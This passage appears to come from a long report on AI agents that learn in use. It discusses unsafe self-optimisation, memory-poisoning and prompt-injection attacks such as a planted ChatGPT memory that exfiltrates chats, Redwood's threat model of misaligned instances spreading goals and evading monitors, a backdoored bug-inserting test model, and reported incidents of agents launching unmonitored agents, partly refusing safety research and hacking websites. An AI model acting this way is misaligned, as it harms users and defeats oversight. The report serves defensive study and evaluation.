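Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the agent answers. It looks for warning signs, such as a note about someone other than the person asking. If it finds a problem, the system can remove the note, answer without memory or ask for verification. The monitor caught 97% of violations on the medical stream and 98% on the university one. Judging by its scores, about half of its warnings on the medical stream and 60% on the university stream were false alarms, which might be acceptable if a false alarm only makes the answer less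 personal. The study measured how well the monitor predicted violations but did not measure how much safer it made the agents.

### Why failures persist

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that become unsafe often don't recover through further learning. They began with correct programs that checked permission before every protected action, and had AI models repeatedly edit them to cut costs without breaking any rules.

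In one set of tasks, a full permission check used 12 units and the action itself used 1, so ten actions used 130. A program could instead check permission once, save the result and then check only whether the user's access token had changed, which used 1 unit each time. The shortcut was tempting because it reduced the total for ten actions to about 32.

This shortcut passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a user's permission without changing the token, and programs that relied on the shortcut kept acting without permission. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to do work that was still allowed, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All the original programs also stayed correct under the new rules, so the failures depended on the earlier optimisation as well as the rule change.

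Zhang and colleagues identified two ways such failures persist. In the first, the system relies on old test scores. Programs that evolve code often keep an archive of past versions and run the one with the best score. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept an unsafe version in place even though the archive also contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archives under the new rules, all 48 systems switched to a correct version and remained correct on the original tests through 40 more edits. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the systems kept using old scores.

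When the system retested only the version of a program that the AI was about to edit, all 22 unsafe programs kept running, but retesting the version that was about to run removed them all, at least on the original tests.

The other cause is what happens when every option fails. In each round, the AI proposed two new versions, and the system chose from the set A:

A = the current program and the two new versions, minus any that fail the tests

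Under a common rule, the system runs the best program in A and keeps the current one if A is empty. But A is empty only if the current program has failed too, so the rule keeps running a program already found to be faulty. In tests starting from 42 faulty programs, this happened in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. That outcome follows almost automatically from the rule, but the experiment shows that capable models sometimes produce no good new version.

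Memento-Skills has the same weakness, because when a revised skill fails its test, the system restores the version it was trying to fix.

### What helps an agent recover

Recovery also depends on which version of a program the model edits. Zhang and colleagues had three models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, repair 42 faulty programs. After six rounds of editing the faulty version, 14 programs were still unsafe. When the models edited the original correct version instead, only one program was unsafe. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either version, so starting from the correct one may matter less as models improve.

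Editing the original program again, instead of the latest version, helps to remove mistakes but doesn't prevent them. In a longer experiment, 72 programs had to respect a user's consent, and the system ran only half of the test categories for the first few rounds. When the AI kept editing the latest version, 61 of the 72 programs became unsafe at some point, compared with 63 when it edited the original. By the end, 33% of programs were safe when the AI edited the latest version, and 90% were safe when it edited the original.

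The most reliable systems ran the full set of tests from the start. If no new version passed, they could return to an earlier one that passed the current tests, or pause if there wasn't one. Earlier versions had to be retested because some programs that had passed every previous test failed under new rules. These systems ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average. That figure excludes the cost of testing, so a program that runs only a few times might not save enough to cover that cost.

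Lasting recovery is an important result because Chen and colleagues found few studies that checked whether a repair held once the agent started learning again, or whether it also reached everything derived from the bad lesson. The 40 further edits in the archive experiment are a useful start, but Zhang and colleagues had precise rules and could detect every unauthorised action. Few companies could write equally complete tests for good customer service.

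### From the laboratory to products

None of the three studies followed a commercial product with real customers, so their results are not failure rates for one. Most of the models in the self-training experiments were small, and some had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta include safety rewards when they train on user feedback. The hand-written refund memories were extreme, and the agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. A real shop would normally also give its agent a refund policy.

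The incentives are realistic, though. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to a flattering version of GPT-4o, and Composer learned to avoid difficult edits, both in widely used products. The OpenClaw experiment came closest to ordinary use because it ran real agent software with models from 2026, but the researchers wrote the tasks and notes themselves. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their archive test with Casbin, an existing program for managing permissions. Relying on old scores kept unsafe versions running in 12 of 24 histories, and retesting removed them all.

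A company can prevent the refund failure without waiting for better data. The harness could block any refund outside the company's policy, even if the agent still learns the wrong rule from its memory.

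## False or hostile content in memory, and its spread between agents

The agents in the misevolution experiments became less safe without anyone trying to corrupt them. But someone can also deliberately mislead an agent that saves lessons from what it reads. In what security researchers call memory poisoning, an outsider gets a false fact or an unauthorised instruction into the agent's memory, and the agent then treats it as if it came from the user.

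### Why memory makes a planted instruction worse

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. If a web page contains a command addressed to AI systems, an assistant summarising the page may carry it out. Researchers call this prompt injection. If the assistant has no memory, the planted text stops having any effect when the session ends.

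Memory can let false content cause harm long after an agent reads it. Suppose a company's accounts agent reads a false invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent saves the new account number in a note. A month later, in another session, it retrieves the note and pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account. By then the false invoice is no longer in the context, and the note looks just like one that the company's own staff dictated.

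In the first session the text was a claim in a document, but in the second it worked as an instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, which is permission for the stored item to influence a later decision. The company has good reason to keep the invoice on file, but that doesn't justify letting the invoice redirect payments.

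The risk also builds up. If a filter stops 99% of planted instructions, an assistant that encounters 100 of them in a year still has a 63% chance of saving at least one. Each saved instruction can affect every session that retrieves it.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In May the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a working demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. Once a user opened a single untrusted page or document, a planted memory made the app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server, in that conversation and all later ones.

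In September, OpenAI released a fix that closed the route by which the data left the app. Rehberger had reported that route in April 2023, and OpenAI had blocked it that December, but only in the web version. After the September fix, untrusted pages could still plant memories. With memory, a leak that would have been limited to one conversation continued indefinitely.

Rehberger's work was a proof of concept, with no known victims. Deleting the conversation would not have helped a real victim. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that users have to delete the memory itself. The security company Tenable later found seven more weaknesses in ChatGPT, described in its *HackedGPT*. They were present with GPT-5, and some could expose a user's memories or let an attack persist.

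### Companies that plant recommendations

By 2026 ordinary businesses were trying something similar for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies' websites had buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some versions put whole passages of advertising copy into memory.

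Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the businesses sold security products. Free software made the technique easy to copy.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and success varied between assistants and over time. The search covered only links in email, so the practice may have been more common than these figures show.

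The possible harm is harder to notice than stolen conversations, though less dramatic. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant to compare suppliers for a large contract. The answer would look like ordinary research. An assistant that has learned to trust a whole website might also trust comments that strangers leave there.

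Microsoft said its Copilot assistant filters known kinds of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets people view and delete saved memories. It advised users to check where a link leads before clicking and to remove memories they don't recognise. It also gave companies search queries for finding suspicious links in their email and chat systems.

### Defences and their costs

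A developer can stop an agent from saving anything it read in an untrusted source. The harness labels text by origin, so the accounts agent can use an invoice to answer a question but can't save a note from it. This would have helped against Rehberger's demonstration, where the instruction came from a web page. It is less useful against the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because they put their request where the user's own words normally go. The rule also stops the agent from saving much useful information, since most of the facts it learns about suppliers come from their own documents and messages.

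Asking the user to confirm each new note would catch the marketing requests, because few people would knowingly tell their assistant to favour a company they had just come across. But people soon tire of being asked and approve notes without reading them, and an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. A sensible compromise is to ask only about notes that concern money, permissions or whom to trust, and to hold them back until someone answers.

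A second model can check notes when the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built such a monitor, and it caught nearly all the memory-related violations in their simulated offices but also raised many false alarms. But those violations arose by accident, and an attacker can make a note look ordinary. Claude Opus 5.5 stored plausible errors in Zou's experiment, so a well-written false note would probably be much harder to catch than a clumsy one.

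Expiry limits how long a bad note can do harm, but a 30-day limit still leaves enough time to steal conversations or misdirect a payment. It also removes good notes, which the user then has to repeat. The developer has to decide what renews a note. If each use restarts the 30 days, a false note about a regular supplier will never expire.

The last defence is to limit what an agent can do because of a note. The company could require a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account, whatever the agent remembers. OpenAI's 2024 fix took this approach. Attackers could still plant memories, but could no longer use them to send data out. This is the most dependable defence for serious actions because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the bad note. However, it slows work down and requires more human involvement. It also can't prevent biased recommendations, because making recommendations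 is part of an assistant's normal job and needs no special permission.

There is little evidence on how well these measures work against a determined attacker. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on Copilot but gave no success rate for its protections. Chen and colleagues point out that a defence is harder to prove than an attack. One success shows that an attack works, but a repair has to cover every place where the planted content could take effect again. Blocking a payment, for example, leaves the false account number in memory, where it could be used to pay the next invoice.

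### How content spreads between agents

A planted note in one person's assistant affects one person, but it can spread further when agents read what other agents write. In Claude Managed Agents, a note in a writable store reaches every session that shares the store. Coding agents read comments and instruction files that other agents have left in shared code, and agents with web search read public posts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects contact between agents to increase soon, but acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about what this will look like at scale.

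A weight update that teaches a model a bad lesson can affect every user at once, and screening the training data may not prevent this. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

The best-known case of spread through public posts involved Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

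In its apology, xAI said that outdated code in an update had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model, as quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*.

xAI also ran experiments to find out which instructions had caused the behaviour. The explanation that Willison (2025) reproduced identifies three. They told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As a result, Grok put more weight on matching earlier posts in a conversation than on its own values. If those posts contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it. This account is specific and plausible, although xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few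 lines of text and clearing the model.

The next incident is closer to learning. On 9 July xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. xAI explained in a statement, which Willison (2025) also recorded, that the new model had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The public web had served as a shared memory, carrying a name from the earlier episode to a newer model with no memory store and no change to the model's weights. xAI could remove Grok's own posts from X, but not the copies and news reports elsewhere.

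To fix the surname problem, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. This is the same separation of trusted from untrusted text that protects a memory store, and it has a similar drawback, since Grok would also ignore an accurate news report about one of its own faults.

### Redwood Research's argument

In May 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, drew a broader warning from cases like this. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that companies rely too much on tests before release, because an AI that starts out with mostly good motives could acquire dangerous ones in use.

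In Redwood's account, a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, might lead one instance (a running copy of the model) to adopt a harmful long-term goal. Tests before release would probably miss this because they don't include the situation. The instance would then have a reason to spread the goal, perhaps through shared code or public posts, because more copies working towards it would make success more likely. A more capable model might start a copy of itself that the company doesn't know about and use it to alter other instances' memory files, system prompts or servers. Bad tendencies could also spread unintentionally, as instances imitate what they find in their context.

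Redwood considers this the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models available at the time. An AI that became hostile during use could be dangerous at a lower level of ability than one that was hostile from the start, which would have to hide its hostility through most of its training and testing.

Grok is a weak precedent for the most serious version of this argument, because xAI's own instructions triggered the offensive posts and there is no sign that Grok was pursuing a goal. The surname episode supports the more modest claim that one model's odd behaviour can spread to another through text that nobody meant as training material.

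Redwood compared the reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta had published with recent models. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed spread during deployment, although Meta's did give an overall assessment of the risk of losing control.

### Why Anthropic judged the risk low

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that misalignment would not spread far unnoticed. Inside the company, instances could communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which automated monitors or employees might read. The model didn't appear to use encoded reasoning, and recent models had struggled to invent ciphers that a monitor couldn't break. A first attempt at spreading a harmful plan would probably fail or be detected. There was less monitoring outside the company, but few people there had access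 to the model. Evading all these checks would also take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually showed.

Anthropic also argued that if a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. Suppose each of 300 instances has a 1% chance of being noticed. The chance that somebody notices at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

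This assumes the chances are independent. If all 300 instances pass on the same innocent-looking sentence, a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it every time. Anthropic limited its conclusion to attacks that take days or do repairable damage, which seems right, since noticing a problem afterwards doesn't help if the harm is permanent.

In one of its own tests, Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, the kind of test it runs before release, missed the model, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this type. Monitoring the model's behaviour did catch it. The audit's failure is the kind of blind spot that worries Redwood, but the success of monitoring is a reason to think such a model would not go unnoticed for long.

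Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, but expected the argument based on the model's limited skill to fail soon. It also criticised Anthropic for omitting spread between instances from its overall conclusions. Redwood proposed that Anthropic treat this spread as a separate route to harm and assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment.

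Redwood argues that even if earlier models never spread misalignment, this would give a company only weak evidence that a slightly more capable model won't, because greater ability is what would make spread possible. Misaligned instances might also try only when they have a good opportunity, which would concentrate attempts where they were most likely to work. This possibility weakens the argument that a misaligned instance would be unlikely to appear just when it could succeed unnoticed.

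### Evidence since then

Some of Anthropic's reasons have weakened. Few people had access to Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic released Mythos in June. Anthropic's August risk report also described gaps in monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an incident in which an employee's agent started unmonitored agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent accidentally deleted other people's jobs. In another case, Claude partly refused to help with safety research, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they read a notebook.

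Anthropic's arguments in August pointed to a very low risk from misalignment, but the company rated it "low" to allow for its uncertainty. thezvi accepted that rating but doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. thezvi lists eight routes to harm from the report, and none of them is spread between instances, so Anthropic had not adopted Redwood's first proposal in that form.

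Anthropic attributed the incidents to Claude pursuing a task narrowly and recklessly, and to its tendency to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. Both faults can occur without a harmful long-term goal or contact between instances, so the incidents are better evidence of gaps in monitoring than of the spread that Redwood describes.

Companies could measure how content spreads between agents without waiting for an incident. They could add a note to one agent's memory that gives it a harmless but distinctive habit, such as an odd way of naming files, let it work alongside other agents for a month, and count how many pick up the habit. They could then delete the original note and see whether the habit disappears.

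## Testing a system that keeps changing: the proposal to evaluate trajectories

A safety test measures a system only on the day of the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shows how the result can become outdated using a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then learns from its users for six months.

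### How a test result expires

Some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from them how attacks work, and after six months it can give much more than limited help.

Its refusals weaken for a different reason. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals testing their own systems. Suppose 95 out of 100 are telling the truth. If CodeBot gives in, all 100 are satisfied, including the five who meant harm. Nothing in the feedback counts against giving in, so a model trained on user satisfaction learns to give in whenever someone objects.

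CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers its users. Repeating the original tests would then give a falsely reassuring result.

CodeBot is a thought experiment about weight updates, and according to the article, continual learning in the most capable models is some way off. But the problem doesn't depend on weight updates. In experiments, agents that only keep notes have already become much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

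In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from 2025, Stephanie Chan applies the same argument to model cards, the documents in which developers publish a model's test results, and to alignment training, which uses feedback from people or AI to teach a model how to behave. Both are designed for a model that won't change afterwards, and both are too expensive to repeat often. If every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, as Chan imagines, there would be 720,000 new versions a day, and nobody could write a model card for each. Chan's argument is less certain for alignment training, because a short round of training on safe answers restored most of the safety that one self-trained model had lost.

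### The behavioural profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the path a system takes as it learns. They compare systems by behaviour, because internal states can't be compared when one may be a folder of notes and another billions of weights. Each system gets a behavioural profile, a short list of scores for its capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests or telling the truth. Psychologists similarly describe people by a few lasting traits instead of their whole life histories.

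A turn is one exchange, and a session is a series of turns that share a context. The profile after turn t of session s is written b(s, t), and the behavioural trajectory is the sequence of these profiles from release onwards. For example, CodeBot might begin by solving 10% of a set of hacking exercises and refusing 99% of malware requests. After a hundred sessions, it might solve 40% of the exercises and refuse 80% of the requests.

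The profile needs to be broad, because training one tendency can change another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality and the model began to mention goblins more often. The profile leaves out the agent's tools and permissions, and particular facts such as a stored password. Testers have to track these separately, because an agent becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to a payment system, even if its profile hasn't changed.

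### Sandboxes and predictive monitors

To find out which profiles a system can reach, evaluators would build a sandbox, a controlled environment where copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use:

1. The evaluators supply the inputs. They can write them in advance, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task.
2. The system responds and gets feedback from fixed rules, a simulated person or its own reflection.
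3. It updates its notes or weights as it would in real use.
4. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning, measures the profile and then lets learning resume.

Without the pause, the system would learn from the test itself. Simulated users need to react to the system because its behaviour affects what it experiences next. For example, customers who easily get refunds may ask for more. A system that recognises the sandbox may behave differently there, as CodeBot did with its evaluators. Chen and colleagues point out that blocking one bad action doesn't show that its cause is gone, so testing should also continue after a repair.

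Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a predictive monitor to anticipate what will happen to one customer's agent, since a sandbox shows only what could happen to a system in general. The monitor would forecast the agent's later profile from its current state and likely next interactions. Developers could train it on the sandbox runs, each of which provides examples of a state, the interactions that followed and the profile measured afterwards.

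The monitor should also give reliable probabilities. Of the agents it gives a 20% chance of becoming unsafe, about 20% should become unsafe. A bank could then stop an agent from saving new notes before any unsafe behavior appeared. The monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built for office assistants is a step in this direction, but it predicts only whether the next answer will misuse a note, not how the agent will behave fifty sessions later.

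### How many evaluations one test needs

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also provide a good model for a sandbox test, because they gave the same questions to read-only copies of a growing memory. A similar test of a bank's customer service agent, which keeps notes but has fixed weights, might look like this:

| Part of the test | Number | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated customers, each with a separate copy of the agent | 30 | 30 copies |
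| Repeats of each customer's history | 3 | 90 trajectories |
| Sessions in each trajectory | 100 | 9,000 sessions |
| Measurement points, one every 20 sessions | 5 per trajectory | 450 saved memories |
| Questions at each point, half on safety and half on ability | 80, each asked 3 times | 108,000 answers |

The evaluators would also ask the 80 questions three times with an empty memory, which adds 240 answers and gives them a starting point for every trajectory. The total is 108,240 graded answers, 451 times as many as for an agent that never changes.

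At ten cents an answer, that comes to about $10,800, plus the cost of the simulated sessions. A bank could afford this before release. But if it had a million customers with one session a day each, running the same 240 checks after every session would take 240 million answers and cost $24 million a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want to sample trajectories in advance and forecast the rest.

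The repeats are necessary because agents' scores vary even when they learn nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a three-point fall in the bank agent's score could be chance. To save money, evaluators could use optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test early once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

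Tests spaced too far apart can also miss temporary faults. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* could detect the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance at the start of a new task, because its main experiments tested the model after every update. The bank's test could miss a fault that appeared in session 21 and disappeared by session 39. Asking ten safety questions after every session would help, but would add 90,000 answers.

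Thirty customers is also a small sample. Even if all their agents stayed safe, up to about 9.5% of customers could have histories that make the agent unsafe, because a sample of thirty would miss all such customers about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the bank would need to test about 3,000 simulated customers without a failure, and they would have to resemble its real customers.

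### When small differences grow

A forecast works only if similar agents with similar experiences stay similar. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the same correction, and one records it as "use UTC" and the other as "usually use UTC". A customer then asks for a report in local time. The first agent uses UTC, receives a complaint and writes a new note that customers' wishes override the project's rules. The second uses local time and learns nothing. Because of that one-word difference, the first agent now has a much broader rule, which could affect its decisions about security or payments.

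In a chaotic system, a small difference d grows exponentially on average:

d(n) = d(0) × e^(λn)

Here n is the number of sessions, and λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the difference grows. If the difference doubles every session, λ is about 0.69, and a difference of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 sessions. Weather forecasts are limited for the same reason, even though meteorologists understand the physics well.

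Two studies give some evidence of this sensitivity within a single task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences led to different solutions. This happened even with the model's randomness setting at zero. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared a model's internal states in nearly identical runs. The states stayed close while the model chose the same words, then separated quickly once one word differed.

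Neither study tested learning across sessions. Individual runs by the coding agents went very differently, but the agents' total scores stayed within six points of each other. A behavioural profile averages over many tasks, so it may be easier to predict than any single conversation. Memory could make the profile harder to predict, since an agent can store one unusual event and use it in every later session.

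### When there are several end states

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. The agent in the refund simulation could keep explaining policy or handing out refunds, and one highly rated refund seemed to determine which. If the simulated customers in a sandbox never made an unreasonable request, evaluators would see only the safe pattern, however many times they ran the simulation.

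*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found a mild version of this within conversations. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request, and 33% of the time if they hadn't. Some of this persistence may come from the experiment placing similar requests next to each other.

If those probabilities stayed constant, the influence of the first reply would also fade. The gap between 90% and 33% is 0.57, so after five more turns the influence would shrink to 0.57⁵, or about 6%. The models would end up refusing about 77% of requests whichever way they began. The experiment therefore shows that models tend to repeat themselves. This is weaker than showing that they have several permanent end states. For agents that learn over months, the argument for such end states still relies mainly on theory and on examples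 like the refund simulation.

Both obstacles are hard to rule out. One pair of diverging agents shows that a system is sensitive, and one bad trajectory shows that a bad end state exists, but no number of good runs proves that either is absent. An attacker could also search for inputs that lead to a bad end state.

### Two objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the filters companies already use to check a model's outputs may not be enough for a system that keeps learning. They expect filters to still catch clearly harmful outputs, but note that developers calibrate today's monitors on the version they release. As the system learns, a monitor may block answers that are now fine, or miss misbehaviour that didn't exist when the developer built the monitor.

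This is a good answer for faults that show up only across many replies. Each message granting a refund may be polite and harmless, so a filter that checks one message at a time would let them all through. The answer is less convincing for fixed limits, such as a block on refunds outside the bank's policy, because these work whatever the agent has learned.

A more fundamental objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles, so prediction is impossible. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say that only experiments can settle it, and that developers can design systems to be more predictable. One way is a contractive update rule, which makes differences shrink. Suppose an agent rates an action by a running average:

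new rating = 0.9 × old rating + 0.1 × latest result

If two agents start with different ratings and then have the same experiences, only 12% of the difference remains after 20 updates. The drawback is that useful old lessons fade just as quickly.

Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates before someone checks it, or add a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. The limit is the most practical of these ideas because it works even if long-range prediction fails. A bank that had tested its agents over 100 sessions could stop them from saving new notes after the hundredth until someone had reviewed and tested their memories. These measures are voluntary, though, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think regulation will probably be needed too.

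### Drift limits, internal checks and audits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several other approaches, including a limit on how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Evaluators would retest a system that crossed the limit. This requires a way to measure drift. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) calculates a drift score from how closely an agent's behaviour resembles examples of good and bad behaviour. A bank could use a simpler measure and retest an agent whenever its refusal rate fell by five percentage points.

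A limit that tight needs many questions. If the true refusal rate is 95% and the bank has 40 questions, chance alone typically moves the result by 3.4 points, so false alarms would be frequent. With 400 questions, the typical error falls to 1.1 points.

The bank should also compare each version with the one it first tested, not just the previous one, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores every update against the version that was on the road at the start. It also counts the individual cases that got worse, which an average can hide.

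Another approach is to check the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This would be faster than asking the model thousands of questions, and might reveal damage before behaviour changed. The Oxford article acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns. Inspecting the weights also wouldn't reveal changes in an agent that had updated only its notes, so researchers would have to check whether the refusal features still became active with those notes in the context.

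Frequent audits of the system in use would show how it behaves with real customers, but only after those customers had been exposed to any fault. Chan warns that a model may also adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. Testing a copy and then discarding it prevents the model from learning directly from the test. But a developer who keeps releasing whichever version passes may still be selecting for good test results instead of good behaviour.

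Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources. Classifiers can screen a model's behaviour while it runs, and those that read its internal activity can work about as well as a separate language model with a fraction of the computation. Metamorphic testing checks that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, and this test remains valid even if the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

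### What readable memories add

When an agent learns by writing notes, a monitor can examine what it has learned as well as what it does. A reviewer might notice "refunds satisfy customers" in an agent's memory before the agent gives another refund. Notes can also help explain a trajectory. If the bank agent refused less often at session 60 than at session 40, an evaluator could read the notes it added in between.

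But reading the notes isn't enough. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a change in an agent's memory doesn't prove a lasting change in its behaviour. The agent may never open the new note. More worryingly, behaviour can get worse even when every note looks harmless, as it did when agents with many routine notes exposed more passwords.

Evaluators can test a memory's effect by changing it and running the agent again. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses this idea to build a monitor that links possible drift to a particular memory while the agent is working. To prepare the monitor, the researchers branched the agent's run at each action and changed one of the memories it had retrieved. Changing one memory at a time can miss a problem that either of two memories would cause alone, because the unchanged one still causes it.

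### Who runs such tests

As of December 2026, no developer or government institute appears to have published a full trajectory test, which would follow a learning system over many sessions and measure both its abilities and its safety. Companies monitor more than they used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also monitors its most advanced models in most settings where people use them. This is close to an audit in use, but it doesn't forecast how a system will change.

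Anthropic called in November for tests of how a model responds as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Such tests would cover learning within a session, but not notes or weight updates that last beyond it. The UK AI Security Institute's recent evaluations include simulations of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. These simulations compare one released model with earlier ones.

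Academic benchmarks are closer to the proposal, but most measure performance. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a long sequence of related problems, sometimes changes the environment partway through, and rewards the system for using what it has learned. Letta's *evaluating memory in production agents* describes tests that use memories from the company's own working agents, including an office manager and a personal assistant. Letta runs each scenario with the original memory, which is often messy, and with a cleaned-up version. The company could turn this into a basic safety test by saving each agent's memory at several dates and checking whether the agent, using each saved version, still refuses the same requests it should refuse.

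## Tracing and undoing what a system has learned: records, rollback and deletion

Tests will miss some faults, so a company also has to be able to find out later what its system learned, where it learned it and how to remove it. That depends on provenance, the record of where a stored item came from, who or what wrote it, and when.

In a hypothetical case, a shop's coding agent prepares a new release of the order service and limits it to 5 database connections. The live service needs about 200, so customers can't check out until an engineer raises the limit. The agent got the number from a note it had written five weeks earlier, while working on the test system: "The order service uses at most 5 database connections."

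### What an investigator needs

To explain the outage, an investigator needs six records:

1. The model version, down to the exact checkpoint and any adapter.
2. The harness version, with its tools, permissions and settings.
3. The full context the model had when it chose the limit.
4. The notes and skills the agent retrieved, in the wording they had that day.
5. The origin of each one. Jayaram and colleagues want every note to lead back to the task record, user, agent, model or policy that produced it.
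6. The update that created or last changed each one, and who approved it.

Some products provide part of this. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that its Copilot coding agent lists the person who assigned a task as co-author of each commit (a saved code change) and adds a permanent link to the session logs. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed open format, links individual lines of code to the conversation, model and tool version that produced them. It has no standard field for the notes an agent retrieved, though a developer could add one. A model name can also be too vague. When Cursor was releasing a new Composer checkpoint about every five hours, a name and a date would still have left four or five possible checkpoints.

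Together, the six records prove only that the note was in the context. To find out whether it caused the mistake, the investigator has to rerun the task several times with the note and several times without it, because results can vary even when nothing has changed. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of one agent. If the agent chose 5 connections in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly caused the mistake.

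### Notes that cite their evidence

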